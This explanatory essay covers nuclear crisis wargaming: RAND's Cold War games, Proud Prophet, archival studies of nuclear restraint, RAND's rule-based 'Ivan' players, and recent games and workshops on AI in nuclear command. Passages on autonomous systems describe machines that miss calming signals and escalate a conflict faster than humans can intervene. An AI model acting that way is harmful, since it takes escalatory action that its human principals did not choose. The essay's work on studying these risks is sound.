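# Wargaming as a method for testing how humans and machines behave together in nuclear crises

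## What a nuclear crisis wargame is and how a machine enters it

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict and then deal with the consequences. The modern form comes from Prussia, where two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote rules in the 1820s for moving troops in a mock battle, and the chief of the general staff introduced their game to the army. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), the armed forces of most nations have since used wargames for training and planning. People who study nuclear war have a further reason to use them, because there are almost no real events to observe.

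No two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) calls this the "0-n problem", meaning a sample with no cases. When the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, no other country had any. India and Pakistan both had nuclear weapons when they fought in 1999, but neither used them.

Other methods only partly fill the gap. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues (2022) reviewed these alternatives in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*, which describes a game they designed for research. Datasets of past wars and crises contain only conflicts that happened, fought with the weapons of their time. Mathematical models usually assume rational and well-informed leaders. Survey respondents can react to a hypothetical crisis, but they may not feel part of it after reading a short description. A wargame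 also uses real people, but involves them in a simulated crisis for hours.

Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the shortage of data worse. There is no historical case of a leader consulting a modern AI system about an incoming nuclear strike, and the systems that would matter most are either secret or not yet built. *Play to prevent* (Rautenbach, 2025) treats this as a problem of method, because researchers can't watch the leader or inspect the machine and so have to generate the evidence themselves.

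### One turn of an invented crisis

Perla, Weuve and colleagues studied why professional wargames fail and divided such games into parts, including objectives, a scenario, rules, participants and analysis. A single turn of a simple game shows what most of these parts do.

In an example game, two invented nuclear states, Aldria and Corvan, both claim the same strait. The objective is the question the game is designed to answer. In this case, the researchers want to know whether a government in a crisis will move its nuclear forces to protect them, and whether it considers how the move will look to the other side. The scenario is the background story. A collision has sunk an Aldrian patrol boat and killed eleven sailors, and Corvan has announced a missile exercise. Five players sit in one room as Aldria's cabinet, and five more sit next door as Corvan's.

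The turn opens when the control team, which runs the game and which many practitioners call the "white cell", gives the Aldrian players a one-page briefing. Satellite pictures show twelve of Corvan's mobile missile launchers leaving their base. The players ask whether the launchers carry nuclear warheads, and the control team replies that Aldria's intelligence service does not know. The players may talk for forty minutes, which represent six hours in the game, and give at most three orders. The defence minister wants to scatter the bombers across civilian airfields so that one strike cannot destroy them all. The foreign minister would rather wait, because the move will frighten the public. The president sends the bombers out and offers Corvan talks at the same time, without anyone asking how the bombers will look on Corvan's radar.

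Both cabinets hand in their orders, and the control team decides what happens as a result, a step called adjudication. Corvan's players had in fact sent the launchers out for the announced exercise and meant to bring them home the next morning. The designers have set a two-in-three chance that Corvan sees the bombers before it reads the offer of talks. An umpire rolls a die and gets a three, so Corvan sees the bombers first. Its cabinet begins the second turn facing what looks like preparation for an attack.

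The die deliberately introduces chance, which the UK Ministry of Defence holds must feature in a wargame because it is always present in war. Other games decide outcomes differently, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* lists expert judgement, agreement among the players, fixed rules and computer simulation as possible methods. The choice matters for research because an umpire who decides freely how Corvan's radar crews and generals respond can steer everything that follows. The British handbook warns against adjudicators who become a "dominant player". Free judgement also makes a game hard to repeat exactly, since another umpire, or the same one on another day, may rule differently.

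After the last turn, the players explain their decisions in a debrief. Aldria's president might describe the bomber order as the cautious option because it removed any need to strike first. No one could learn that from the written orders alone. Panda and Reddie regard the debrief as essential, especially when a game runs only once or twice, because much of the value lies in how and why players reached a decision.

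The two cabinets' exchange is an example of escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It was inadvertent because Aldria meant to move the bombers but did not foresee the effect. Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, an image that the American nuclear theorist Herman Kahn made famous in the 1960s. The low rungs are protests and shows of force, the middle ones are conventional fighting and nuclear alerts, and the top ones are nuclear strikes of growing size. Researchers also use the ladder to measure escalation. Letchford and colleagues describe how an analyst can label each round by what the players did in it, such as "conventional conflict" or "nuclear attack", and then look for what preceded the escalation. A weakness of this method is that it assumes everyone agrees on the order of the rungs, and Aldria did not see moving the bombers as a step up.

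### Training, exploring and testing

A staff college can run a crisis as a training game, in which officers learn by practising working under pressure. The same crisis can also be used in an analytical game, where other people learn from what the players decide. NATO Allied Command Transformation also makes this distinction, but adds that most games do some of both.

Many analytical games are exploratory. A sponsor facing an unfamiliar problem gathers knowledgeable people and runs the game once or a few times to see what happens. A common form is the tabletop exercise, in which players talk through their responses to a scenario. Proud Prophet, a US game of 1983 that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, is a famous exploratory game. Such games are good for finding things that nobody had thought to ask about, but they cannot show how often those things would happen. If Corvan goes to nuclear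 alert in one game, the researchers have learned that a plausible group of people can get there by a plausible route, but another group might have chosen to telephone instead.

To test a hypothesis, researchers need an experimental wargame. They run the game many times under fixed conditions and randomly assign players to versions that differ in one or a few features, called treatments. For example, half of the Aldrian cabinets could receive only the satellite report, while the other half also receive a computer's estimate that Corvan is about to attack. If the second half scatter their bombers more often, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, the estimate is the likely cause.

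Both the British and the NATO military handbooks list among the limits of wargames that they are not reproducible and that they suit qualitative analysis, because people given the same situation choose differently. Letchford and colleagues conclude instead that, with enough groups, this variation can be measured and averaged over. They concede that a game simple enough to repeat many times loses some of the detail that makes a scenario feel real, and they found that realism and experimental control conflicted throughout the design. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since the handbooks mostly address detailed games with few runs, and the warning is right for those.

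### Nuclear command and control, and where AI fits

In the invented crisis, the players simply received satellite pictures. In a real one, the pictures would pass through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch decisions. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars track the missile's flight. Operators judge whether the signal is real, officers brief the head of government, and if an order comes, the network carries it to the crews who control the weapons.

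Automation entered this chain decades ago. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use fixed rules to recognise a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate. Newer software, such as Pathfinder at the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which was previously held in separate systems.

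The case for AI as a safety measure is also strongest in early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives several examples. In 2024, the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect abnormal readings from a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors matters because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms.

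Further along the chain, the tasks become less well defined. In intelligence work, image-recognition software can follow mobile launchers and submarines, and language software can search diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension. In planning, software can forecast an adversary's movements or draft and compare possible responses. Decision-support systems are closest to the leader, and give a human decision-maker assessments, forecasts or recommendations. Agahi's distinction between detecting a launch and understanding it is relevant to all of these tasks. For example, a program could have counted Corvan's twelve launchers correctly without recognizing that they were on their way to an exercise.

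Outsiders cannot say exactly how far this has gone. In March 2026 the commander of US Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, said AI was "now integral" to its mission of interpreting large streams of data (cited by Daryl Kimball in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Three months later, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both can be true, because general-purpose analysis tools can reach a nuclear headquarters without anyone setting up a nuclear AI programme. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* makes much the same point about intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

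Few analysts expect a government to hand the launch decision itself to software. In its 2025 posture statement, Strategic Command promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, and Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees that agreement as a sign of growing international consensus. Enthusiasts for military AI also want humans to keep the launch decision. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to understand how crises escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably bring more risk than benefit. Rautenbach adds that governments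 of large nuclear states also have a self-interested reason to keep humans in charge, because they worry about losing control.

Promises of this kind are hard to verify, and they cover only the final decision to launch. Suppose Aldria's president keeps sole authority to launch, but has six minutes, a screen showing an 83 per cent probability of attack, and no other way to judge the launchers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that anyone can say what meaningful human control would mean in that position. Rautenbach points to a conventional precedent, Israel's Lavender system, which generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that human checks on its output took as little as 20 seconds. Their account remains largely unverified, but it describes a human who was in the loop and added very little. If people make the decision and machines shape what they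 know when they make it, people and machines need to be tested together.

### Four places for the machine

A game designer can put the machine into Aldria's crisis in four ways, and each produces data on a different question.

The simplest way to include a machine in a wargame is to write it into the scenario. The briefing tells the players that Corvan has handed part of its early warning to AI, but the game uses no real AI. This is the only way to study a system that is secret or does not exist yet. It shows how people act on their beliefs about such a system, though those beliefs may come more from films than from knowledge of the engineering. Because the players never see the system's actual output, the game cannot show how they would treat it.

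The machine can instead advise Aldria's cabinet, which receives assessments or recommendations during play, either from a working model or from a text that the researchers wrote beforehand. The researchers then record whether players follow, question or ignore the advice, and whether they show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. With a prepared text, every group sees the same words, and the researchers can make the advice wrong on purpose. A working model can answer follow-up questions, as a real adviser would, but its advice may differ between groups.

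When the machine plays Corvan, human players face it as an opponent. Rautenbach reports a worry that autonomous systems might act on a tactical opening and miss a signal meant to calm things down. Aldria's offer of talks, sent while its bombers were moving, is such a signal, and this type of game could show whether a model recognizes it. It could also show whether people threaten, trust or forgive a machine as they would a human government, provided the researchers control whether the players know they are facing a machine.

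Finally, models can play every role. These games take up no officials' time, and a computer can run them in large numbers. Many practitioners would not call them wargames. NATO's definition of a wargame includes human decisions, and Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat contests between language models as wargaming, because they produce data on language models and say little about how people would handle a crisis. The objection is sound as far as human behaviour goes, but it leaves open whether a model tends towards escalation or restraint as a crisis gets worse, which a government would want to know before buying an adviser built on it.

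## One-off games with officials and experts

Suppose the crisis between Aldria and Corvan is played only once and ends in a nuclear exchange. If the scenario and the umpires were fair, the researchers have learned that sensible people can reach that outcome, how the players reasoned on the way, and perhaps what the planners had missed. They still do not know how likely the outcome is, because they would expect it if nine groups in ten went nuclear but could also see it if only one in ten did. They also cannot tell which feature of the game caused it.

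These limits have long been familiar. *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* (Shubik and Brewer, 1971) describes the complaint that free-form games, in which players may try almost any move, are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. It also describes the complaint that rigid rules prevent players from exploring any possibility the designers left out.

### Two Cold War games at RAND

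By the mid-1950s, both kinds of game existed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. Two of its divisions built rival games, both called the Cold War Game, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs them from the archives.

RAND's mathematicians ran the first of these games. Olaf Helmer, who helped design it, hoped that it could predict the consequences of a US strategy, so the rules represented the world in numbers. Together, the players ran nineteen countries with simple economies, and could trade, form alliances, subvert governments or fight. A table set the damage from hydrogen bombs. In one case, the target lost half its capital and 30 per cent of both its population and its forces. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union used hydrogen bombs early on, and a third player, who ran a fictional Middle East, then occupied them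 both. The final round covered about two years of simulated time and stopped when atomic war broke out.

At RAND, the social scientists Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues wrote a game in which specialists played the governments they studied. Players could attempt any move unless the referees judged it unreasonable. They submitted their moves in secret, but the referees could leak them to the other side, in full, in part or in distorted form. A "Committee on Nature" added events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. RAND played the game four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior diplomats took part alongside RAND staff in the last game, which took a month. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of the four games. W. P. Davison of RAND later described players' "sense of crushing responsibility", and observed that people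 who had demanded bold policies in print became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised.

*Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the difference to realism, which engaged the players' emotions and made them feel the weight of their decisions. This may be right, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two games also differed in their rules, players, length, secrecy and refereeing. In one play of the social scientists' game, the Soviet team chose a peaceful foreign policy, which gave the Americans little reason to consider nuclear weapons. Four plays is also a very small sample. If half of all such games ended in nuclear war, four in a row would still avoid it one time in sixteen.

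The peaceful Soviet policy divided NATO because the European players would not pay for more forces until they were convinced that the weapons and tactics made sense. While trying to repair the alliance, the players worked out conditions under which the United States might share nuclear weapons with its allies. Participants judged this analysis one of the game's most useful products, and its value did not depend on how often the same events would recur. Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued their games partly for such leads to further research, although they also hoped to test strategies before anyone tried them in the real world.

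Davison took the format to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the political scientist Lincoln Bloomfield adopted it. Thomas Schelling, an economist and theorist of nuclear deterrence, developed games about superpower crises. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Cold War crises suited the method because two adversaries mattered far more than anyone else, so the control team could play the other states, and because events moved fast enough that top leaders would make the decisions themselves. Schelling saw games as a way to "think through critical details under hypothetical circumstances" (quoted in Lytwyn, *Understanding Future Conflict Escalation Dynamics with Analytic Gaming*).

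Some officials who played found the games convincing. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide, remarked that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are" (quoted in Ludvik, 2019, *Article Review 120*). In 1964 Schelling and two RAND colleagues, Robert Levine and William Jones, argued about the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games in a series of internal drafts. Levine republished the whole exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues persisted. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) draws on three RAND games to compare escalation in play with escalation in real crises.

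The influence of these games on policy is harder to judge than their realism. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research*, a promotional brochure, traces the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 RAND game, but RAND has an obvious interest in that story. Games about Vietnam in 1964 produced a good forecast that had no effect. According to Harvard Political Review's *Games Without Frontiers*, the teams ruled out a nuclear attack and ended up in a quagmire, with North Vietnam countering every American move. The agency that ran the games relied on the Joint Chiefs of Staff to report to President Johnson, who preferred to talk to close friends over lunch.

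### Proud Prophet

In Proud Prophet, the 1983 game, by contrast, the people it was meant to inform were playing. According to War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by the former Pentagon official Frank Jones, Schelling proposed a game to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made the highest US decisions. They acted through stand-ins because Weinberger thought that players would behave differently if they knew the two men were involved, and that a leak could alarm the Soviet Union. Schelling directed the control team. Several hundred people took part in twelve days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks from 13 June.

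The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital, and NATO needed four days to identify the source. Soviet and allied forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides moved on to larger weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe. They explained themselves over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strategic strikes followed against military targets, including a naval base at Baltiysk, and also damaged nearby cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins, but the American and Soviet heartlands were still untouched. Weinberger then took the last step in NATO doctrine, a general nuclear response against military and urban-industrial targets. Rautenbach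 quotes the final message, "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." The simulated war killed half a billion people.

American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, and NATO's doctrine relied on that restraint. The Soviet team did not show it, and Jones concludes that the US players misunderstood Soviet doctrine. But Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as US experts understood them, so the game could not show what the Soviet Union would have done. A single play was still enough to reveal that two groups of American specialists were working from incompatible assumptions.

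Rautenbach credits the shock of the game with helping to move US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The best evidence comes from Paul Bracken, a strategist who chronicled the game. In his account, Weinberger and Vessey found many strategic concepts irresponsible or unworkable and immediately rejected them. These included early use of nuclear weapons and launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land.

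The government has declassified the after-action report only with heavy redactions, and the released text omits the findings and their implications for policy. The public account therefore depends largely on Bracken and on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger. Even if senior leaders changed their minds, that would not prove that the war plans changed. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* describes how, in 1982, the actual plan lacked options that presidents and defence secretaries had asked for, and launching under attack had become virtually automatic.

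Other events could also explain a shift in US policy. In February 1982 Reagan's national security adviser arranged for him to learn about the nuclear war plan, and a nuclear exercise called Ivy League took place that year. In the autumn of 1983 NATO held Able Archer, which practised switching from conventional to nuclear war. A presidential advisory board later judged that it might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger", according to the National Security Archive. Historians still dispute how dangerous Able Archer was and, as The Week reports, whether it changed US policy. Proud Prophet probably affected the people who played it, but how much of any later change in policy it caused is unknown.

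### Restraint in 26 archived games

Jones argues that Proud Prophet was no aberration, because games in 2004 and 2018 ended in similar ways. A list of games that went badly cannot settle whether such endings are typical. It is better to count outcomes across a body of records. Pauly (2018) did this in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, using declassified and other archival material from 26 US political-military games held between 1958 and 1972, in which senior political and military figures faced both nuclear-armed and non-nuclear opponents.

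Players used nuclear weapons in two of the 26 games. In both, US troops were facing serious defeat, and the participants regretted using them. To explain the restraint in the other games, Pauly searched the records, including the debriefs, for five kinds of reason. Fear of retaliation (deterrence) appeared in twelve games, the view that the weapons had no military use (practicality) in nine, worry about how others would see the players (reputation) in eight, the belief that using the weapons was wrong (ethics) in three, and the wish to preserve the tradition of not using them (precedent) in one.

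Nuclear use in two of 26 games does not imply an eight per cent chance of nuclear use, because the games had different scenarios and so were not repeated trials, unlike the many plays of SIGNAL. Even if all 26 had been identical, the result would fit an underlying rate anywhere between about 1 and 25 per cent. The scenarios also differed in how tempting they made nuclear use. Ludvik points out that Pauly's appendix describes the earliest game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". NATO did not use nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union crushed Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and that restraint is unsurprising. DETEX is more informative because its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could, and the players still did not see how using them would deter further attack.

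Ludvik also considers about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. Pauly coded the DETEX passage as ambiguous, although it reads like an argument from practicality. In EPSILON 72, participants said both that nuclear weapons had no real role in the limited action they faced and that they feared escalation, but Pauly recorded only deterrence. In most games players gave several reasons, so it is hard to tell which would have been enough on its own. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only reason in one, SIGMA I-64.

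Ludvik still takes the rarity of ethical arguments as evidence against a strong "nuclear taboo", the theory that leaders avoid these weapons because they find them morally unthinkable. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* suggests instead that players acted on moral feelings they could not express in their professional vocabulary. It is impossible to tell from the records which reading is right, because people often explain their own decisions badly. The records do show that many players took the games seriously. Of the 77 participants who reported their feelings about the MIT games, about 65 per cent described their emotional involvement as "extreme" or "intense".

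Pauly also found that the elite players were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. This is evidence against using students or the general public as substitutes for officials, though it doesn't show whether the officials were good substitutes for presidents. The elite players' caution is also hard to reconcile with Proud Prophet, whose players were as senior as any and destroyed Europe in the game. The reason may be that they were carrying out war plans in a war that the other side had started with biological weapons. Twenty years of changes in doctrine and weapons may also matter. Because each game was played only once, the records can't separate these explanations.

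### Programs that played the superpowers

By the late 1970s the Pentagon's advisers were unhappy with both of their main tools, human wargames and mathematical models. Nobody could reproduce the wargames, and the models, though reproducible, left out most of the rich context that the wargames provided. RAND tried to combine the two in the RAND Strategy Assessment System. *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* (Bennett and Davis, 1984) describes the system as a simulation of global war in which a program could replace any or all of the players.

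Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986), in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking*, gave several reasons for having a computer program play the Soviet leadership. Few specialists were available for the role, and human teams varied in skill. An analyst who wanted to expose an American team to a particular kind of Soviet behaviour needed an opponent that behaved that way every time. Writing the program might also make strategists say exactly when they thought a government would use nuclear weapons.

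No one knew how a Soviet leader would decide, so RAND wrote several alternative models of one, called "Ivans", and American counterparts called "Sams". For each model, the analyst began with a short essay on the leader's world view and temperament, then filled in a checklist that covered matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons. The analyst then sketched how this leader would think in a few key situations and turned the result into a large number of if-then rules. One Ivan, for example, had a rule to treat NATO mobilisation as warning of a general conventional war in Europe.

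During a simulated war, an Ivan worked through these rules in a fixed order. It assessed the situation, revised its assumptions about the opponent, and projected how events would develop. It then set a limit on how far it would escalate and chose objectives and a war plan. Before carrying the plan out, it could test it in a simulation of its own and reconsider if the result looked bad. Its model of the opponent could be wrong, so two programs could misread each other much as two governments might. A separate program calculated the results of combat, and another made decisions for countries other than the superpowers. Analysts with little programming experience could read the rules, change them and look up why an Ivan had made a decision.

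A program of this kind makes a game repeatable. An analyst can run the same war twice, change one rule and attribute any difference to it, but the result is only a finding about the rules. Davis and colleagues knew that no one could validate those rules in the ordinary sense, since there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars to compare them with. They called it an "article of faith" that a stable and rational leadership would show consistent patterns of behaviour, and they left out the personal and domestic political pressures on real leaders. They set a lower standard: the program should usually do as well as a human control team, consider what experienced officials consider important, and help analysts see where they disagreed. They expected users to find a few of its decisions funny and to overrule some of them.

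By that standard the early reports were favourable, although they came from the builders. In *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, Davis (1989) used the programs to examine flexible response, the NATO strategy of meeting an attack with gradually stronger force. He reported that having to write explicit rules could change basic views about escalation, and he saw "enormous, even revolutionary, potential" in the method. RAND was still developing the system in 1990, when Davis and Howe described models of theatre commanders in *Representing Operational Strategies and Command-Control in the RAND Strategy Assessment System (RSAS)*. The Soviet Union dissolved at the end of 1991, ending the contest for which RAND had written the Ivans and Sams.

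Researchers continued to want games they could repeat. In the same year as Davis and Howe's paper, Niblack and Kanter (1990) described in *Superpower Crises in a Less Confrontational World* a crisis game for human players that they had designed so that researchers could change key variables and run it again. They said political-military games did not typically have this requirement. Three decades later, Davis returned to automation with Bracken, who had written about Proud Prophet. In *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, Davis and Bracken (2022) want AI to help players understand how an adversary might see a crisis, including the adversary's mistakes. This had also been one purpose of the Ivans.

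### Autonomous weapons in a conventional conflict

RAND's earlier programs replaced players, but in a later RAND game, human players commanded forces that could act without them. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, used this exploratory game to examine what happens to deterrence when machines make some of the decisions. The game concerned a conventional conflict, so its results are relevant to nuclear war only because a conventional war could escalate into one.

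Players could choose how much autonomy their systems had, meaning how much a machine could do without a person's approval. Raising a system's autonomy became a way to show resolve and commitment during the conflict. This fits Schelling's view of a crisis as a competition in risk taking, in which a government shows it is serious by accepting a greater danger that events will get out of hand.

In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The Aldrian crisis can illustrate how this might happen. Aldria sets its naval drones to return fire without human approval, and announces this to show that it will not back down. A Corvan patrol craft, whose captain has misread a chart, fires a warning shot. The drones sink it within seconds, and Corvan's own automated defences destroy the drones. All the machines have followed their instructions, and the two countries have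 fought a battle that neither cabinet chose. Letting the drones fire without approval made Aldria's threat believable, but it also left no time for anyone to ask what the warning shot meant.

Wong and colleagues also suggest that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding human signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. The game's results were mixed on whether people have to be present for a deterrent to work. Crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally.

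These are sensible hypotheses, and one-off games are good at finding links like the one between signalling and autonomy, because players came up with it while trying to win. The finding about speed needs more care, because when a game includes weapons that do not exist yet, someone has to decide in advance how fast they react and how often they make mistakes, and those assumptions can produce escalation by themselves. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would need other groups to play the same conflict with slower machines. Wong and colleagues recommended further games on additional scenarios, including some at the strategic level.

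### A workshop on AI in nuclear command

Five years later, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, held a scenario exercise focused on AI in nuclear command, *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). It brought more than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society to Washington on 10 April 2025. The designers, who included Mishra and Reiner, used invented futures so that participants could speak without revealing secrets.

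They built four worlds by varying how deeply states had put AI into nuclear command and how well international rules governed it. In the first, AI is widespread, but nearly all nuclear states have accepted limits on it after AI errors almost caused nuclear disasters. In the second, states race to adopt AI without rules. In the third, humans make the nuclear decisions, and states allow AI only in support work such as maintenance. In the fourth, the United States and China restrain their use of AI, while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea do not.

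Groups listed eight to ten decisions or events that would have to happen by 2030 for their world to come about. They then discussed that world's risks, opportunities and possible safeguards, and how AI would affect warning, targeting and decision support. The Institute for Security and Technology asked them not to "fight the scenario", meaning they should accept its premises even if they found them unlikely.

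Rautenbach describes the event as a structured tabletop exercise, and it differed greatly from Proud Prophet. Under the published instructions, participants have no opposing team, no orders to issue and no machine output to accept or reject. Players in the institute's earlier tabletop exercise did receive machine advice.

A workshop like this can still inform a more controlled study. An engineer may know that a safeguard will not work, and an officer may know that nobody would have time to use it. Their discussion can also make a vague worry testable. For example, the scenario in which humans keep control includes a "silent drift" towards dependence on software that filters intelligence, even though official policy still forbids AI from making decisions. A researcher could test this by giving some cabinets filtered intelligence and others the raw reports, then checking which notice a missing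 fact.

The workshop cannot show that such drift happens, because the designers wrote it into the story. The same applies to the arms-race scenario, whose premise is that AI shortens the time for decisions and raises the risk of a pre-emptive strike. If participants agree that this world is dangerous, their agreement is not independent evidence about AI.

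## Repeating a game under controlled conditions and measuring rare outcomes

Researchers cannot tell from a single game what caused its outcome, so Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, recommend running games with and without the feature being studied. One of their example questions is whether decision-support algorithms make nuclear command more dangerous.

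### Turning a crisis into an experiment

In the experiment where only half of Aldria's cabinets see a computer's estimate that Corvan is about to attack, the researchers recruit 200 people, form forty cabinets of five and use a random draw to choose which twenty get the estimate. If people could choose, those who trust computers might all sign up for the version with the estimate, and any difference in the results could come from their trust rather than the estimate. A random draw tends to spread such people across both versions, along with other differences that nobody thought to measure. It also makes the game less realistic, because a real president picks ministers who may have worked together for years, while the draw produces a cabinet of strangers.

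All forty cabinets have to play the same game. In the one-off version, the Aldrian players could ask whether the launchers carried nuclear warheads, and the control team could improvise a sensible reply. In the experiment, the team must give every cabinet the same prepared answer and refuse questions it did not foresee, even though real ministers would send someone to find out.

Changing only one thing between the groups is hard. The computer's estimate gives cabinets an extra warning of attack, and that warning alone could make them scatter their bombers. To isolate the effect of the machine, a human analyst should give the other twenty cabinets the same warning in the same words. This comparison is still artificial, since a government that buys new warning software will probably change its training and procedures too.

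Letchford and colleagues also want the game to record players' behaviour automatically, because note-takers miss things and interpret what they hear. This favours typed messages over conversation. They want the game to be neutral as well, so that nothing in it pushes players towards the result the researchers expect. One way to protect neutrality is to limit contact between researchers and players, although confused players then have nobody to ask.

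These drawbacks are part of what *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) calls the "wargamer's trilemma", a conflict between usefulness for analysis, realism and player engagement. A game with many possible moves can be more realistic and engaging, but it spreads players' choices across more options, so researchers need to run more games to find a pattern. If they simplify the game too much, players may get bored and stop thinking about their moves. *Wargaming as a Methodology* (Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer, 2021) therefore treats how experimental a wargame is as a matter of degree.

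Free adjudication by a control team can spoil the comparison. In the one-off game, fixed odds and a die decided whether Corvan saw the bombers before it read the offer of talks. If umpires decided this instead, differences between them would add noise, which more games would average out. The greater danger is an umpire who knows which cabinets have the computer and expects them to be jumpy. This umpire may read their orders as more threatening and make Corvan respond more harshly, so that those games escalate because of the umpire. Another forty games with the same umpire would repeat the error. Goldblum and Reddie also worry that a control team could steer a game towards a result its sponsor wants, such as a justification for a weapons programme.

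Researchers can hide from the umpire which version of the game the players have, or use written rules to decide everything. Written rules prevent players from trying moves the designers did not think of, the old complaint about rigid games.

### How SIGNAL works

SIGNAL, short for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, relies on written rules. A team from the University of California, Berkeley, and several US national laboratories built it to study an old argument about tailored nuclear weapons, which have special effects such as a small, precise explosion or an electromagnetic pulse that disables electronics. Supporters think these weapons strengthen deterrence, because an enemy might doubt that a president would answer a small attack with a huge bomb. Critics think leaders would be more willing to use a weapon that kills fewer civilians, and say that a country under attack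 cannot tell whether the incoming warhead is small. The argument revived in 2018, when the United States announced plans for a new low-yield warhead.

Three players run the fictional countries of Green, Purple and Orange on a map of hexagons, with small neutral states between them. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. Orange has none, but gets extra resources and a bonus point. Players are scored relative to each other on the towns, cities and bases they build, the resources they control and the home territory they keep. These goals give them reasons to fight but don't force them to.

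The game lasts five rounds, and each round has three phases. In the signalling phase, players place tokens on hexagons where they might act and lay action cards face down. The back of a card shows whether it is for building, conventional force or nuclear force, but not exactly what it does. If Purple lays a nuclear card and puts a token on one of Green's cities, Green can see the threat but cannot tell whether Purple means it. Green might offer a trade or lay a nuclear card of its own. Because a player may place twelve tokens but only eight cards, some tokens have to be bluffs. Laying a card costs money even if the player never uses it.

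In the action phase, players take turns playing a card on one of their tokens or passing, until everyone has passed. The game picks the starting player at random each time, so no player always has the first chance to strike. In the upkeep phase, players collect income, check that they can feed their populations and update their scores.

The experiment varies which nuclear cards Green and Purple hold. In the control games, they have only high-yield weapons, which permanently destroy six hexagons. In the treatment games, they also have a precise low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a pulse weapon that disables whatever is on one hexagon.

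SIGNAL has a board version, which takes about four hours with instruction, and an online version, which takes about one. Board players can read each other's faces, but they record their own moves on paper, and important remarks go unrecorded. The online version logs every message and move, including cards that a player lays and then withdraws, perhaps because a threat worked. Its players are anonymous, and many came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

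Reddie, Booth and colleagues found that players treated a large country at the top of a map as Russia and the region to its west as Europe, although nothing on the map identified them that way. To discourage such associations with the real world, the designers chose unfamiliar shapes and avoided the colour red. They also left out a time scale, so one player can build a city in the time it takes another to launch a missile.

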